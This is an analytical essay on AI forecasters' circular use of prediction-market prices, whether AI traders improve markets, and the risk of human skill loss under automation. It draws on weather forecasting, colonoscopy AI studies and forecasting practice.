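AI forecasters often use market prices as evidence. FutureSearch recommends giving its system the market price, and three of the leading systems on ForecastBench in April 2026 included it in their prompts, according to Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). News organisations also publish the odds. IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms* reports that Kalshi has partnerships with CNN and CNBC, and that Polymarket has one with Dow Jones. An AI forecaster's bet can therefore move a price that news stories report and other forecasters then treat as an independent opinion.

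Suppose a parliament is equally likely to pass or reject a bill. Then a news report appears that is twice as likely to be published if the bill will pass as if it will be rejected. The odds of passage should double from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67% chance. One AI forecaster reads the report and buys contracts until the price reaches 67 cents, and a newspaper writes that the market gives the bill a 67% chance.

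A second AI forecaster finds the report, the price and the newspaper story. If it treats them as three separate pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, it gets:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or odds of 8:1, which is an 89% chance

The true chance is still 67%. Over many such bills, a forecast of 89%, which counts the evidence three times, has an expected Brier score of 0.27, where lower is better. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by ignoring the report and staying at 50%. The correct forecast would score 0.22.

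If the second forecaster bets on its estimate, it may push the price towards 89 cents, and a third will then find an even higher price. A trader who realised that all the evidence came from one report could sell at 89 cents and expect to make 22 cents per contract. That would correct the price, but the trader would need enough money and must not have made the same mistake. Such a trader is less likely to exist if most traders use similar models.

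A more careful forecaster would treat the report as already reflected in the price and correctly answer 67%. But a reader who sees the same figure from the market, the newspaper and the AI may think that three independent sources agree, even though a planted report would make all three wrong.

Many prices that journalists quote come from markets with little money in them. Bellwether, which tracks election markets, found that almost 60% of the markets the media cited over 30 days in September and October 2026 had too little trading for reliable reporting. In 99% of about 15,000 markets on the US midterm elections, a single bet of less than $100,000 in mid-October could have moved the price by at least five percentage points. These figures come from a Bloomberg article summarised in Russian in ПРАЙМ's *Win or loss* (2026).

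Kalshi replied that a mispriced market offers traders free money. It cited a study in which a large purchase raised a price and other traders brought it back down within nine seconds. Traders can reverse a bet that quickly if they have a good idea of what the price should be. But in the example of the bill, they would see a real news report that seemed to justify the rise.

### What AI adds once the price is known

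If AI forecasts only repeated the market price, they would add nothing to the market. *AIA Forecaster* tested this by finding the weighted average of the AI's forecast and the market price that gave the best Brier score. The AI was not given the prices and was blocked from the main prediction-market sites, though it could still have read news stories that quoted the odds.

| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Weighted average | Weight on the AI (95% interval) |
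|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) |

On heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either. A forecaster can therefore add useful information even if it is less accurate than the market, but its bets should follow the weighted average rather than its own forecast. If the price is 40 cents and the AI's forecast is 70%, the weighted average is about 50%, so a trader should stop buying at about 50 cents, not 70, to avoid overpaying.

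The evidence is weaker for systems that see the market price before they forecast. Murphy compared such systems with a baseline that repeats the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Over 200 past market questions, Murphy's own system scored 2.3 points higher than the baseline. On the 100 questions that each answered, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.9 points lower than the baseline and a system called Foresight scored 0.6 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant.

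ForecastBench's basic models rely heavily on the market price. Dominus found that they did better with the price than without it in 29 of 30 runs. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, GPT-4o did worse on market questions when it saw news articles as well as the price. Its Brier score was 0.104 with the articles and 0.085 without them (lower is better). This may be because it reacted to news that traders had already taken into account, as the second forecaster does in the example of the bill.

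Averages may understate how much AI can add on uncertain questions, where it matters most. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the market. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%.

### Whether AI traders improve the market

AI traders could make prices more accurate on questions that people neglect. About 70% of Polymarket's closed markets never attracted $10,000 of trading, according to a CNBC analysis reported by Money.bg. Few people would spend hours researching a question on which they can win only a few hundred dollars, but an AI forecast costs a few dollars. Astral Codex Ten expects that hundreds of AI agents could bet on each question, and that markets could then let anyone submit their own questions. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets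 For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi has published plans to let users request a new market, such as one on the weather at a particular place and time, and ask professional traders to quote a price.

Market prices also seem to contain errors that AI traders could correct. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's odds from the day before each of 645 primary elections in 2026. In competitive races, underdogs won about 30% more often than the odds implied, according to HR News' *Betting on the Ballot*. At that rate, candidates priced at 20% would win about 26% of the time, and an AI that bought their contracts would make money and move the price closer to 26%. An AI that uses the market price as the starting point for its forecast could instead inherit the bias.

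But AI traders may avoid small markets for the same reason people do. *Prediction Arena* (2026), an experiment in which AI models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives its models search tools that filter out Polymarket questions with too little money or trading. Between November 2022 and February 2026, Della Vedova's bots made about $1.2 million from Polymarket's smallest markets and $35.1 million from markets with more than $10 million of trading.

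A more serious objection is that AI traders could drive away people who have unpublished information. Suppose a campaign volunteer knows that her candidate has more support than the polls show. She buys 100 contracts at 60 cents when the true chance is 70%, so she expects to make $10. She also makes five bets on other races because she enjoys it, but she knows nothing special about them and loses an average of $1 per bet to faster traders. Overall, she still expects to make $5. If AI traders improve and raise her average loss to $3 per bet, she expects to lose $5 overall. If she then stops betting altogether, the price for her candidate stays at 60 cents, and AI traders can't correct it because her information was never published.

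Better AI forecasts of public news could make most prices more accurate and a few much less accurate. This is still only a theory. Yale finance professor Theis Ingerslev Jensen, quoted by Money.bg, thinks accuracy depends more on who trades than on how much they trade, as long as skilled traders have a reason to take part.

Unequal access to AI tools could drive people away too. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told AFP that AI forecasters would soon dominate these markets and that ordinary bettors without expensive AI tools might no longer be able to profit. His company sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in saying this. Jeffrey Liang won the summer Metaculus Cup with a bot that cost a couple of thousand dollars, which suggests that a good forecaster doesn't have to be expensive. But better forecasts might not help ordinary bettors much if, as Della Vedova found, the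 winners profit mainly by getting better prices.

### What data would settle the question

Bots can raise trading volume even while people leave, so a better test of whether people are staying would be to track human accounts and check whether they stop betting after AI traders arrive, and in which markets. Researchers could also check whether prices still move after people bet and stay at the new level, which would suggest that those people had information the price didn't yet reflect. Polymarket's public ledger records every trade, but not who controls each account or whether an AI chose the bet.

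The platforms could run a proper experiment by admitting AI traders to a random half of new markets and comparing how accurate the prices are a week before the outcome. Suppose AI traders improved the average Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106, the gain from combining AI forecasts with prices on heavily traded markets. If scores vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.15, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting this gain would need about 14,000 markets in each half:

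2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.005² ≈ 14,000

That is feasible because Polymarket has closed roughly 900,000 markets, judging by figures in Money.bg. The number needed would be higher in practice, since many markets depend on the same event. Researchers can run smaller versions in the laboratory. The software in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) creates a separate market for each combination of AI traders, starting price and other conditions.

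Developers could deal with the circular use of prices more easily by having their systems make one forecast without the market price and another with it, and publishing both. For the first forecast, the system would also have to ignore news stories that quote the odds.

### Rules for automated bettors

Kalshi and Polymarket both allow software to place bets. The enforcement measures reported in 2026 mostly concerned people with inside information and don't affect an AI that bets on public news. Kalshi flagged more than 400 suspicious trades between January and mid-May, more than twice as many as it investigated in all of 2025, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026). ПРАЙМ reports that Kalshi also fined three political candidates who had bet on their own elections and banned one of them for five years.

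US regulators disagree about who should supervise prediction markets. The CFTC treats the contracts as financial derivatives. State gambling regulators say that sports contracts work just like sports betting, which most states restrict to people aged 21 or over, while prediction markets accept traders from age 18 (AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan 2026* (2026)). Neither position depends on whether a person or a program placed the bet.

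Della Vedova argues that ordinary traders lose mainly because they get worse prices than bots, a problem that rules against unfair information advantages may not address. He suggests requiring brokers to seek the best available price for their customers and to report how well they do. These reports would be hard to standardise because the results depend on which price counts as fair, and he found that a commonly used benchmark gives misleading answers.

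## Weather forecasters and the loss of human skill

American weather forecasters have worked with computer forecasts since the late 1950s. Computers at the National Weather Service simulate the atmosphere, and a statistical step called Model Output Statistics (MOS) converts the simulation into local temperatures and chances of rain. Forecasters call the result guidance, and they can change it or publish it unchanged.

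Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that many forecasters had stopped changing the automated guidance they received. A forecaster could come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman, who headed the National Weather Service's scientific division for the western states, called this "meteorological cancer" because it spread slowly. Forecasters had little reason to resist it, because they usually drew criticism when they departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom drew praise when they were right.

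Some managers wanted to confine forecasters to the first few hours of each forecast and let the computer do the rest. Snellman doubted that people who normally passed on the computer's guidance could take over in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who never practise before an important game. J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, had written to him that forecasters no longer met every day to discuss the weather map, and wondered whether they still learned how the atmosphere works.

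Snellman had little evidence that forecasters' skill had declined. The accuracy of Chicago's forecasts had slipped over six years and then recovered, and he admitted that this could have other causes. He had better evidence that forecasters still had knowledge that was missing from the computer's forecasts. In airport forecasts from 1976, forecasters predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, and MOS predicted 11%. These percentages ignore false alarms. The weather service's official scoring rated the two sets of forecasts about equal, so forecasters got no credit for catching more of the conditions that matter most to pilots.

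### How far forecasters stayed ahead

Official records from the 1970s support part of Snellman's account. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found that local forecasters still beat the guidance on temperature and rain, but their lead had generally shrunk over five years.

Forecasters kept their lead over computer guidance longer for some variables than for others. *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) compared forecasts for 80 American sites from 1966 to 2004. Forecasters were consistently more accurate than the guidance for the day's maximum temperature, and their lead stayed fairly steady in the warm half of the year. For the night's minimum, their lead was very small in the warm half and shrank in the cool half. These results may overstate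 the forecasters' lead, because the comparison used the official guidance, which was not always the best they had.

A shrinking lead over the computer doesn't prove that human forecasters have lost skill. If their average error stays at 4 degrees while the computer's falls from 5 to 4.2, their lead drops from 20% to about 5% even though they are as accurate as before. Conversely, forecasters who start from better computer guidance will publish better forecasts even if they can no longer produce a decent one without it.

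*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined a national office whose forecasters see most of the available models. The table shows how much better or worse the human forecasts were. Heavy rain means at least an inch in 24 hours, and an ensemble combines many simulations.

| Forecast | Compared with | Human forecasts |
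|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, one day ahead, two decades to 2012 | Two American models | 20–40% better |
| Heavy rain, one day ahead, 2008–2012 | The leading European model | 5–15% better |
| Heavy rain, one and three days ahead, 2012 | Ensemble corrected for past errors | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature, three to seven days ahead, 2007–2012 | MOS guidance available eight hours earlier | 7–9% better |
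| Maximum temperature, three to seven days ahead, 2007–2012 | MOS guidance available four hours later | 4–5% better |
| Maximum temperature, five to seven days ahead, 2012 | European ensemble corrected for past errors | Significantly worse |

Forecasters therefore improved on any single model but not on the best automatic combination of models. Their lead over MOS had shrunk over thirty years but grew again between 2005 and 2012, and their lead over the European model for heavy rain nearly doubled in five years. These gains suggest that forecasters were still exercising judgment. Novak and colleagues attribute the gains partly to a new emphasis on starting from the best guidance and changing it only with high confidence.

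The skill that human forecasters retained seems to be knowing when to change the automated forecast. When they changed a MOS temperature forecast slightly, they reduced its error by about 5%. When they changed it by 8°F (4.4°C) or more, which they rarely did, they reduced the error by about 15%. The meteorologist Lance Bosart, whom Novak and colleagues cite, feared that automation would erode this ability in particular.

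Since 2012, weather services have added models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into operation in February 2025, and the US weather agency NOAA followed in December. People still make forecasts too, and the Weather Prediction Center still lists comparisons between its meteorologists' forecasts for four to seven days ahead and those from an automatic blend of models.

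Novak's figures are too old to show whether people can improve on learned models, but they suggest looking at unusual weather. Statistical corrections work best on errors that recur and worst on unusual weather, for which there are few past cases. A model that learns from past weather may have the same weakness. Forecasters would then be left with tasks such as throwing out a simulation with a spurious tropical storm or deciding whether a snowstorm will hit a city, and would have fewer routine forecasts to practise on.

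### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

None of these records shows how well forecasters would do without guidance. In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well Polish doctors did without AI help at four centres that had introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

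The researchers mainly measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. They compared about three months before the tool was introduced with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
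| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, so those can't explain it either.

Other differences between the patients might explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and they performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. Detection was also lower with the AI switched on than before the centres introduced it.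 That difference could be due to chance, but it could also be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors had begun to leave the searching to the AI.

The speed of the change is also puzzling. A change in attention is a more plausible explanation than doctors forgetting how to recognise an adenoma within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with so much experience were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons unrelated to the AI tool, and the same argument makes such rapid forgetting hard to believe. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a tool, as if they were waiting for it to mark something.

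If so, the effect might disappear when the AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
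|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. This is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when researchers measured their unassisted work on others. It is also limited evidence against skill loss, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. And since AI had not helped the experienced doctors, they may never have relied on it.

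*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one centre in Japan that had the AI in half its rooms. It also found no decline in adenoma detection in the other rooms over three years, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. However, three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

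Critics of the Japanese study noticed that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The critics suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In Poland, by contrast, the average number of advanced adenomas found without AI hardly changed. An overall detection rate can therefore mislead about the skill that matters, as the scoring of airport forecasts did in 1976.

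Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, though the study included only six doctors. As of October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of skill loss in just one study, the Polish one. The Polish study is a reason to test for the same effect elsewhere, but it is not good evidence that AI generally makes experts worse.

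### How skill at forecasting world events could decline

There is even less evidence about people who forecast world events. Telling the Future reported in 2026 that the best human forecasters already used AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Stock analysts' forecasts became less accurate, relative to others', after the data service FactSet gave them an AI tool. Neither source tested how well people could still forecast without AI. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat fewer of the bots in summer 2026 than in spring, but this could have happened because the bots improved while the people stayed the same.

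Weather records show that forecasters remained more accurate than individual models for decades, which is somewhat reassuring. But these forecasters had government jobs, forecasts to make every day, and an official programme that had scored them since 1966, and few people who forecast elections or wars have any of these.

Forecasters learn from finding out how often they were right. Suppose a forecaster says 80% about events that happen only 70% of the time. After 100 such forecasts, the observed frequency will typically be within about 5 points of 70%, so the overconfidence will probably show. After 20, it will typically be within about 10 points, and the forecaster can't tell overconfidence from bad luck. Someone who makes 100 such forecasts a year could discover the mistake within a year, but would need five years if AI took over four-fifths of the questions.

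Fewer people may learn to forecast as AI forecasters spread. Superforecasters were discovered through tournaments, which people may be less keen to enter now that AIs can win. Paid work is also at risk, because an AI forecast costs far less than one from a human team. Junior analysts often learn by doing the research for someone else's forecast, but AI may take over that work. *Telling the Future* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take its author a week.

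The loss would be easy to miss at first. Suppose a field has 1,000 forecasters, and each year 5% leave and 50 new people normally join. If only 10 join each year instead, the field will still have about 680 forecasters after a decade, most of them highly experienced. But only about 80 of them will have joined during that decade, compared with about 400 at the normal rate. The shortage will become serious when the older forecasters retire.

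According to *Telling the Future*, AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Someone has to recognise these mistakes, and average scores barely reflect the ability to do so.

Suppose an AI misreads a source on 2 questions in every 100, and each time gives a 90% probability to an event that doesn't happen. A skilled reviewer notices one of the two mistakes and changes the forecast to 50%. That reduces the Brier score on that question from 0.81 to 0.25 (lower is better), but improves the average over all 100 questions by less than 0.006. If the reviewer loses this skill, the number of uncorrected mistakes doubles, but the average score worsens by too little for most organisations to detect.

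A decline in human forecasting could also harm AI forecasting. Weather models rely on measurements and would work just as well without meteorologists, but AI forecasters learn from what people write, and many use market prices that human traders help to set. If people stop working out their own views on elections and wars, AI forecasters will have less information to use, and there will be fewer independent forecasts to compare them with.

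### When a skill can be let go

Some losses of skill are acceptable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who practise a task less can turn their attention to others. A doctor who leaves some of the searching to AI might inspect more of the bowel or judge better which growths matter. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots.

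Weather forecasting offers some support for relying on models. By 2004, local forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature were as accurate as same-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier, and much of the improvement came from better models. Insisting on human judgement can also make forecasts worse. *Recent Developments in Operational Long-Range Prediction at CPC* (2010) describes official American three-month outlooks for temperature and rain from 1995 to 2004. A fixed statistical procedure that combined the same tools the forecasters had used did much better than the official outlooks. The comparison was retrospective, which may favour the procedure, but the forecasters had evidently combined their tools badly.

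Van de Sande and colleagues consider the change unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Calculators mostly meet this standard because they rarely fail, and anyone who doubts an answer can use another calculator or work it out on paper. Autopilots are a more worrying example. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues cite research on pilots whose manual flying suffered from too much automation. They also say their own study generates hypotheses but does not settle them.

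Whether people need to keep their own forecasting skill depends on what the AI is forecasting. A company that needs hundreds of routine forecasts a year, each of which resolves within weeks, can see from the results when its system is failing. It probably loses little if its staff stop making those forecasts themselves. With a rare crisis or an event ten years away, nobody will learn from outcomes in time that the forecast was wrong. Where someone may have planted false news, checking the forecast with a second AI may not help, because an AI that searches the same web may be misled too. In all three cases, people need enough skill to doubt a forecast before the event.

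But routine questions are also the best training for hard ones. A forecaster can't learn from only a handful of crises in a career, just as Snellman's athlete couldn't learn from important games alone.

### Keeping people in practice

Snellman described a remedy his region had already tried. From December 1975, it used the Brier score to measure how much each office's rain forecasts improved on the guidance, and sent the offices a weekly ranking. This gave forecasters credit for departing from the guidance when they were right. Their lead over the guidance, which had been narrowing, grew that winter. Each forecast covered three periods, reaching about 40 hours ahead, and the lead for the second and third periods was the largest on record.

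This is encouraging but weak evidence. It covers one winter, there was no comparison group, and Snellman was promoting the programme. The forecasters had also done slightly worse than usual the winter before, so some recovery was likely anyway. Still, an organisation could easily copy the idea by scoring its analysts on how much they improve on the AI's forecasts. It would have to score every forecast across many questions, or analysts would be tempted to change the AI's forecasts just to be noticed.

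Van de Sande and colleagues propose that clinicians regularly work or do simulations with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Working without AI can harm a patient if a cancer goes unnoticed as a result. Forecasters can practise without that risk to their clients, because they can write down their own probability and still give the client the AI's.

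Forecasting before seeing the AI's answer should help for the same reason. Experiments have found that people who decide first are less likely to accept a wrong answer from a machine, but they measured reliance at the time, not whether people kept their skill over the years. Forecasting first at least produces a record of unaided forecasts, which would reveal any decline in skill. Analysts could also discuss these forecasts with each other, as British forecasters once did over the daily weather map.

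An employer with enough analysts could test whether reading the AI's forecast first weakens their own forecasting skill. It could randomly assign half of them to make a forecast before seeing the AI's and the other half to read the AI's first. After a year, both groups would forecast a new set of questions without AI. They would also review AI forecasts, some based on known errors, to show whether either group had become worse at noticing them.
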